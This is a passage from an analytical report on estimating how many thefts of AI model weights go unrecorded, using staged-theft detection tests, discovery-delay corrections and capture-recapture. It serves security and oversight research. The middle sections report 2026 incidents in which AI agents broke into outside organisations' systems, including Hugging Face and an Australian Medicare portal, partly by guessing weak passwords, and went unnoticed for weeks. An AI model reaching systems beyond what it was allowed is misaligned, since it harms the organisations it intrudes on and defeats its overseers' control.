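Researchers have also corrected counts when detection was much lower. *A Bayesian Spatiotemporal Model to Estimate Disease Burden Using Hospital-Based Active Surveillance* (2026) estimates cases of leptospirosis, a bacterial infection, and puts the chance that an average hospital captures a case at 20%, with a 95% range of 10% to 36%. Dividing the count by values in that range multiplies it by about 3 to 10, even though the model already includes informative priors on how well the surveillance works.

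The leptospirosis example is closer to our situation than the Brazilian one, and errors in p matter far more when p is low. If we estimate p at 88% and it is really 83%, our corrected total should have been 6% higher, but if we estimate it at 18% and it is really 13%, the total should have been 38% higher. *Dogs Detect Larger Wind Energy Effects on Bats and Birds* (Smallwood, Bell and Standish, 2020) makes the same argument for searching with dogs, since finding more of the carcasses leaves a smaller correction and less room for bias. Better monitoring would likewise improve our estimate of the leak rate and catch more thieves.

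### Why pathogen counts contain more information

With a contagious disease, researchers can sometimes estimate p from the counts themselves. Slater and Bebeziqi (2025), in *Modelling Under-Reported Data*, use a model in which each week's cases depend partly on how many people were infected the week before. Suppose each case causes 0.8 others on average, a few more arrive from outside, and doctors report 40% of cases. Their formulas give a correlation of about 0.52 between one week's count and the next, compared with 0.80 under full reporting. The variance of the counts also changes, but in a different proportion, and with a long enough series researchers can solve for p by comparing the variance with the correlation.

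Dividing the reported cases by 0.4 would restore their average number but leave the correlation at 0.52. Using the corrected series to estimate how fast the disease spreads would give too low an answer.

The method relies heavily on the model of how cases cause other cases. *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) shows that, in a closely related model, constant underreporting can look exactly like an infection whose influence fades over several weeks. A researcher who didn't know how long people stay infectious could not tell the two apart.

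One theft of weights doesn't normally cause another, so a series of leak counts has no such pattern to analyse. In principle, we could instead use a factor that affects detection but not theft. Brennan and colleagues describe how researchers can separate the two processes if they know such a factor, or if they know in advance whether some factor makes reporting more or less likely. How long a laboratory keeps its logs affects detection, but it may also be linked to theft, because a laboratory that deletes its logs quickly may be careless in other ways. Four known leaks would also be far too few for the analysis. Direct tests of p are therefore the most practical source of evidence.

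### Do staged copyings resemble real thefts?

Staged copyings may give a wrong estimate of the detection probability because testers don't behave like thieves. An employee who steals a model he already copies as part of his job produces hardly any unusual activity, and a state's hackers may spend months preparing to avoid alarms. If testers just copy a file to an outside account, laboratories may notice them far more often than either kind of thief. Staff may also be more alert if they have heard that a test is coming. Tests can also underestimate detection, because a tester who knows where the alarms are can avoid them more easily than an ordinary criminal can.

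I think the objection is correct, and staging more copyings of the same kind doesn't answer it, because two hundred easy tests would give a precise estimate of the wrong probability. But there are several ways to make the results useful.

The testers can imitate different kinds of thief, such as an outsider with a stolen password or a researcher who already has access to the weights, and estimate a separate p for each. Wind farm surveys need separate estimates for a similar reason. *Searcher efficiency and survey coverage affect precision of fatality estimates* reports that the chance of finding a staged object depended on the search team and on whether the object was a large carcass, a small carcass or a patch of feathers. But each p then applies to fewer known thefts, and the laboratory may not know which kind of thief committed each one.

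Even a separate test can be too easy. The next table shows how much that would change the estimate for the four thefts in the logs. Each entry is the expected total, calculated using the mean of 1/p and a flat prior.

| Staged copyings noticed, out of 20 | Real thefts are as likely to be noticed | Half as likely | One fifth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 168 | 420 |
| 3 | 28 | 56 | 140 |
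| 6 | 14 | 28 | 70 |

We can also start with a number of thefts that would change a decision and use such a table to find what would produce it. Suppose the laboratories would pay for much stricter controls if they expected 100 or more thefts. With three staged copyings noticed, the estimate reaches 100 only if real thefts are about 3.6 times harder to notice than staged ones. People who disagree about p can then argue about whether a factor of 3.6 is plausible, which is easier than arguing about p itself. *Bayesian Inference for Incomplete 2x2 Diagnostic Tables* (2026) recommends checks of this kind whenever researchers must infer both a total and a success probability from a single count, because the choice of prior then strongly affects the result.

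Sometimes we can justify a bound on the number of thefts but not an estimate. If we are confident only that real thefts are no easier to notice than staged ones, the true p is at most what the tests suggest, so the true total is at least what we would estimate from them. In the example, we could then say with 95% confidence that there were at least eight thefts, twice the known number. We could not give an upper limit, because the tests would put no lower limit on p. If we were confident only that real thefts were no harder to notice than staged ones, we could give only an upper limit, which would be 69 thefts with 95% confidence.

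Widening the prior, as Stoner and colleagues did, is a good response if staged copyings could be either too easy or too hard to detect. It isn't enough if we have reason to think they are too easy, because then the centre of the prior is also wrong.

Staged copying also can't show whether the laboratory would tell anyone, so the p from these tests can correct a count from a private incident log but not one from a list compiled from the press. It also doesn't suit leaks that become known through publication, such as those of LLaMA and miqu, where applying it would greatly inflate the total.

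### How to report a corrected count

Public health researchers already have a good format for reporting corrected counts. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many Americans fall ill each year from contaminated food. For each microbe, one row lists the laboratory-confirmed cases, the multipliers for underreporting and underdiagnosis, and the corrected number with a 90% range. The row also lists the share of illnesses that people caught abroad or from something other than food, because the final figure excludes those.

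The published ranges let a reader see which estimates are weak, which the corrected figures alone would not. For *Salmonella*, the corrected figure is 1.28 million illnesses a year, and the top of the range is about twice the bottom. For *Clostridium perfringens*, the team had just 811 confirmed cases and had to use the underdiagnosis multiplier for *Salmonella*. It estimated 889,000 illnesses, with a range from 19,300 to 3.09 million.

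The same format would work for leaks. The table below applies it to a second invented example, in which testers stage 20 thefts imitating each of three kinds of thief. The example assumes that real thefts of each kind are as easy to notice as the staged ones.

| Kind of thief | Known thefts | Staged copyings noticed | Assumed p (90% range) | Expected total | 90% range for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
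| Outsider with a stolen password | 3 | 10 of 20 | 50% (33–67%) | 6.3 | 3–12 |
| Insider with normal access | 1 | 2 of 20 | 14% (4–27%) | 10.5 | 1–35 |
| State hackers | 0 | 0 of 20 | 5% (0.2–13%) | No estimate | No upper limit |

Outsiders committed three of the four known thefts, but insiders account for most of the expected total in the rows where we can calculate that total. The insider estimate is based on one known theft and two tests that were noticed.

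In the last row, the laboratories know of no thefts by states, but they also noticed none of the tests that imitated such a theft. The lack of known thefts is therefore very weak evidence that none happened, although this is the row people would be most tempted to leave out or fill with a zero. The other two rows add up to an expected total of about 17, which should be labelled as excluding states.

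Below the table, the laboratories should state how many laboratory-years it covers, what they counted as a leak, when the tests took place and which priors they used. If they have no test results for a type of thief, they can use reasoned judgment, as Scallan Walter and colleagues did where data were sparse. For most multipliers, that team chose a lowest, a most likely and a highest value, then ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from the resulting distributions. The table should mark any p that comes from judgment instead of a test.

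The raw count should always stay in the table. A reader who thinks laboratories notice only 2% of insider thefts can then replace the assumed p with 0.02 and estimate 50 thefts from the one known case.

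## Correcting a count with discovery delays and overlapping lists

Besides staged copyings, lists of known leaks also provide evidence about missing ones. If a list gives the dates when each leak happened and was discovered, we can estimate how many recent leaks people will find later. If two people compiled lists separately, the overlap between the lists helps us estimate how many leaks both people missed.

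### Leaks that nobody has found yet

A list compiled today can include last year's leaks only if someone has already discovered them. Statisticians call this right truncation because the list leaves out every case discovered after the cut-off date, which is to the right of that date on a timeline.

Suppose discovery delays follow an exponential distribution, which means that a hidden leak is equally likely to come to light in the next month however long it has been hidden. If the average delay is μ years, and leaks happened at a steady rate over the last T years, the share already discovered is:

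1 − (μ/T) × (1 − e^(−T/μ))

If the average delay were two years (an invented figure), people would now know of about 21% of the past year's leaks and 80% of those from the past ten years. If three leaks from the past year were known, the estimated total for that year would be about 14. With an average delay of six months the estimate would be about 5, and with five years it would be about 32.

The average delay among known leaks is shorter than the true average, because any leak from the past year that we already know about must have been discovered within a year. In the two-year example, the delays of those leaks would average less than four months. Even a ten-year record would give an average of only 1.5 years. Statisticians can partly correct for this by comparing each delay only with delays that were possible for a leak of that age, but with a four-year record they can't tell how many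 delays last longer than four years.

Truncation also makes a count of zero less informative. If nobody knows of any leaks from 100 laboratory-years of work in the past year, that is about as informative as a complete record of 21 laboratory-years with no leaks. The upper bound on the leak rate rises from 3% to 14% a year, even if people eventually discover every leak.

The correction adds only leaks that somebody will eventually discover. If people eventually discover 30% of all leaks, they would have discovered roughly 6% of last year's so far (0.3 × 0.21). It is also easy to correct for the same delay twice by mistake. If a laboratory stages a copying and gives its staff three months to notice, it measures the chance of discovery within three months. It should then apply the result only to real thefts that it noticed within three months.

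### The insurers' method

Insurers have to set money aside for claims "incurred but not reported", such as those from workers who have breathed in asbestos but won't fall ill for decades. Their standard method, the chain ladder, uses the growth of earlier years' counts to predict the growth of recent ones, without assuming an exponential distribution. The example below applies it to invented leak counts.

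| Year of leak | Known by the end of that year | Known a year later | Known two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Year 2 | 5 | 10 | |
| Year 3 | 6 | | |

The first counts for Years 1 and 2 totaled 9 leaks, and the counts taken a year after each totaled 18, twice as many. The count for Year 1 then grew by another quarter. If later years follow the same pattern, Year 2 will reach 12.5 leaks and Year 3 will reach 15 (6 × 2 × 1.25). The corrected counts of 10, 12.5 and 15 are rising, although the latest counts of 10, 10 and 6 make leaks appear to be getting rarer.

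The method doesn't work for a year with no known leaks, because any multiple of zero is zero. Insurers in this situation often estimate the expected number from other evidence and add the share that should still be undiscovered. If we expected five discoverable leaks a year, and 79% of last year's had yet to be discovered, we would add about four.

Both versions assume that people will discover new leaks about as quickly as they discovered old ones, but events in 2026 showed that the speed of discovery can change suddenly.

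### Delays in the 2026 intrusions by AI agents

We rarely know when someone copied a model's weights. We have much better dates for several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. These weren't leaks of weights, so they don't belong in a leak count, but they show how long a digital intrusion can go unnoticed.

| Intrusion | When it happened | Who found it, and when | When the public learned of it |
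|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 16 July |
| Three organisations, during Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI, by 12 August | Late September |

Hugging Face found its intruders within five days, but it didn't know whose they were. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day. It had missed earlier chances. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning its research network, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs. The measured delay can therefore vary by days or weeks, depending on whether we count to the first alarm, to the identification of the source or to the announcement.

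The Anthropic cases took longer to discover, with 12 to 16 weeks passing before the earliest was found. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The models attacked three real organisations using basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

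Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from government emails. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the Medicare portal, which publishes health statistics. About eight weeks later, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident. OpenAI took another four weeks to email the agency responsible, which first saw the message the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from the first access, when it was still 18 June in some time zones.

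The most recent of these intrusions was the first to come to light. An estimate of the typical discovery delay based on the Hugging Face case alone would have been a few days, even though agents had already broken into other systems weeks or months earlier. A public list compiled on 30 June would have included none of the cases in the table, although at least two had already happened.

### How one discovery led to others

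Reviews after the Hugging Face case uncovered earlier intrusions. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's announcement. It started reading old test records on 23 July and by the next day had found all three incidents among 141,006 test runs. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion while reviewing what it described as billions of runs.

OpenAI is still looking for incidents. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports another intrusion in June, into a New South Wales government website, and quotes the company as saying it is working back through its records "month by month". TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) says the total covers notices sent by 26 September. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026), the review could take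 months, and OpenAI had found nothing more severe than the Hugging Face attack.

A hundred notices from OpenAI don't mean a hundred break-ins, because the company also warns organisations when it is unclear whether the information its agents reached was meant to be public. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California counts incidents rather than notices. Its attorney general says Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

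The delay calculation fails for a wave of discoveries like this because its formulas treat each discovery as a separate event, and here one announcement set off searches that found many old cases at once. If OpenAI is also working backwards from the latest month, the older months will appear to have few cases until it reaches them, whereas discovery delays usually make the recent months look too low.

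One theft of weights could prompt a similar search, but that search would probably find less. Anthropic could look back to April because it still had a record of what its models did in each test. A laboratory that kept its access logs for 90 days would have had nothing from before 24 April if it had searched on 23 July.

### Estimating a total from two lists

Ecologists often estimate an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and later catching a second group. If a quarter of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about a quarter of the population. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with lists of leaks.

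Suppose model owners have pooled a private list of 12 leaks, and outside researchers have compiled their own list of 10. Four leaks are on both lists, so there are 18 different leaks. (All these numbers are invented.) The owners' list includes four of the outsiders' ten leaks, or 40%. If it also includes 40% of all leaks, the total is 12/0.4, or 30. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

N = (12 × 10)/4 = 30

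About 12 leaks would then be missing from both lists. The formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, and it fails if there is no overlap. Chapman's version reduces the problem by adding one to each number and subtracting one at the end:

N = (13 × 11)/5 − 1 = 27.6, or about 28

The estimate is still rough, with a standard error of about 7, so an approximate 95% range runs from the 18 known leaks to about 41.

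Several things have to be true for this to work:

- The two lists use the same definition of a leak and cover the same period.
- Every entry is a real leak, and we can tell when two entries describe the same one.
- Being on one list doesn't make a leak more or less likely to be on the other.
- All leaks are equally easy to find, at least for the people compiling one of the lists.

Matching entries is difficult. If we failed to recognise one of the four shared leaks, the overlap would fall to three and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate would rise from 30 to 40. For a few days in July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating the same attack without knowing it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It learned that they were investigating the same attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging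 Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

A press report can make it unclear whether incidents are new. NDTV describes "previously undisclosed" failures in which four Anthropic models reached outside systems. But the cause, an internet connection left open during tests with a partner, matches the company's July account of three incidents. Someone using both accounts might count anywhere from four to seven events, depending on how much they think the accounts overlap.

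Ecologists have this problem too. *Probit models for capture-recapture data subject to imperfect detection* (2014) re-examined a study that identified black bears in Michigan by their DNA and found signs of errors in reading the DNA. Such an error can make one bear look like two, so a match is missed and the population estimate is too high.

### When one list feeds the other

The two lists in the example give us three of the four numbers in this table.

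| | On the outsiders' list | Not on the outsiders' list |
|---|---|---|
| On the owners' list | 4 | 8 |
| Not on the owners' list | 6 | Unknown |

If the lists are independent, (8 × 6)/4 = 12 leaks are missing from both lists, and the total is 30. If being on one list triples the odds that a leak is on the other, 36 are missing and the total is 54. If being on one list cuts those odds to a third, 4 are missing and the total is 22. All three totals fit the three known numbers equally well.

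*drpop* (2021), which describes software for such estimates, therefore says that researchers must assume some independence between the lists. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) shows that one assumed relationship between the cells is enough to calculate the total. With two lists, though, we have no spare data to check that relationship.

Copying is the most obvious way for lists to become dependent. Suppose the outsiders read the owners' announcements and add three leaks they had missed. Their list grows to 13 and the overlap to seven, so the estimate drops from 30 to 22 even though nobody has found a new leak. If they copied all eight leaks they had missed, the estimate would drop to 18, the number already on the two lists, and the record would appear complete.

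Public lists of AI incidents are likely to have this problem. The AI Incident Database entry on the Hugging Face attack links to both companies' statements and to press reports about them. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry on the same attack, is dated 21 July, the day of OpenAI's announcement. An overlap between these two lists shows that both draw on the news.

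The victims' own discoveries and the developers' discoveries make a better pair of lists. For four of the intrusions that developers found, we have reasonable evidence about whether the victim noticed. Hugging Face noticed, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not, and the published timeline suggests that the Australian agency learned of its intrusion from OpenAI. That puts the victims' chance of noticing at one in four, with an exact 95% interval from 0.6% to 81%. The attack on Hugging Face was also far larger than the others, so it was presumably easier to notice. OpenAI could improve this estimate by asking the more than 100 organisations it notified whether they had already noticed. If a quarter of 100 had, the interval would narrow to roughly 17–35%, though it would apply to intrusions and not to thefts of weights.

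### Leaks that are easier to find than others

Two lists of leaks can be statistically dependent even if their compilers never communicate, because some leaks are easier to find than others. The two invented examples below use the average number of leaks each list would include.

| | Same leaks easy for both lists | Each list finds different leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Published leaks | 10, with an 80% chance of being on each list | 20, with a 10% chance for owners and 90% for outsiders |
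| Concealed thefts | 50, with a 10% chance of being on each list | 20, with a 40% chance for owners and 2% for outsiders |
| Owners' list | 13 | 10 |
| Outsiders' list | 13 | 18.4 |
| On both | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Lincoln-Petersen estimate | 24 | 94 |
| True total | 60 | 40 |

In the first example, most of the leaks that appear on both lists are published ones, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. In the second, owners notice quiet thefts and outsiders notice files on the internet, so few leaks appear on both lists, and the lists look much less complete than they are. Estimates from real lists of leaks could therefore be too low or too high. Underestimates are a familiar problem in ecology, according to *Probit models for capture-recapture data*, but *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that ignoring differences in how likely cases are to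 be listed can bias an estimate "in arbitrary ways".

Estimating published leaks and concealed thefts separately would, in principle, correct the error in both examples. But in the first example, the expected number of concealed thefts on both lists is only 0.5. Usually the lists would have none in common, so the estimate would require dividing by zero.

About 24 equally detectable leaks would, on average, produce the same two lists as the 60 leaks in the first example, and more data would not necessarily let us distinguish the two cases. The statistician William Link showed in 2003 that, even with more lists and any number of cases, different but reasonable assumptions about how detectability varies can predict almost the same data from populations of very different sizes. This is the same non-identifiability that prevents us from separating λ and p in a single count.

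One response is to estimate a minimum instead. Anne Chao's lower bound uses the number of cases on exactly one list, f₁, and on exactly two, f₂. With two lists, it adds f₁²/(4f₂) to the number of known cases. In the example with 18 known leaks, this gives:

18 + 14²/(4 × 4) ≈ 30

The result is almost the same as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, but we read it as "at least 30" because, if the same leaks are hard for everyone to find, the true total must be higher than an estimate that assumes all leaks are equally easy to find. This lower bound doesn't hold if owners and outsiders tend to find different leaks. In the table's second example, Chao's formula would give about 103, more than twice the true total of 40. Chance can also push the estimate above the true total when the lists are short.

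Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, suggest a different compromise, which is to estimate only the number of cases whose chance of being recorded is above some threshold. This makes the estimate much less uncertain. For leaks, this might mean estimating how many had at least a 10% chance of reaching a list, and saying that the number leaves out the rest.

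### The dispute over modern slavery

Researchers have used the same approach to count people who are hidden from the authorities. It is usually called multiple systems estimation when there are more than two lists. Bernard Silverman used six lists to estimate that there were 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery in the UK, and the government published his estimate as part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

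With six lists, a known victim can have any of 63 patterns of presence and absence, so researchers can estimate how some lists depend on others. They still have to make an assumption about the 64th pattern, absence from all six. In *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, Silverman (2019) later re-examined his own method and found that a small proportion of the possible models of dependence between lists gave rather different answers, and that other ways of choosing a model might select one of those. He developed a Bayesian method that gave stable answers, at least for the data sets he tried.

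Stable estimates can still be wrong, and nobody has a true count of victims to check them against. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, therefore test the method on parts of the data where the truth is known. For example, researchers can treat one list as the whole population, then see whether the other lists produce the right total. Passing such a test is encouraging, but everyone on that list had come to somebody's attention, and people on no list may be quite different.

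Even with six lists and a government's help, the estimate depended on how Silverman modelled the links between lists. This seems the most important lesson for leaks, because an estimate from two short lists of leaks deserves considerably less trust.

### Leaks that can never reach a list

Neither method can count leaks that have no chance of discovery. If a thief keeps a model offline and the owner's logs have expired, the theft may never appear on any list. The delay method predicts only discoveries that will eventually happen, and capture-recapture estimates only leaks that at least one list could have included.

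In the example with two lists, the estimate is 30 leaks. If half of all leaks could never reach either list, the true total would be 60, and if 90% could never reach them, it would be 300, but the lists would look the same in each case. Staged copyings avoid this problem because testers know about every copying they stage and can count the ones that leave no usable trace as misses.

### Is the record of weight leaks large enough?

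Only four leaks of model weights are well documented, which is too few for capture-recapture. A common rule of thumb is that at least seven cases should appear on both lists. If each list independently included 40% of leaks, we would need about 44 leaks to expect seven matches. If each included 20%, we would need 175. All four known leaks also reached the public through announcements or the press, so two careful outsiders would probably list the same four and estimate a total of four, no matter how many thefts went unreported.

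We know the discovery delay to within a week for only two of the four leaks, which is too few to estimate an average.

We can still try different delays to see how much they matter. The record begins in October 2022, a little over four years ago. If leaks happened at a steady rate and took an average of six months to discover, people should already have found 88% of the leaks to date that they will ever find, and the four known leaks would suggest a total of about five. With an average delay of two years, the total would be about seven, and with five years, about 13.
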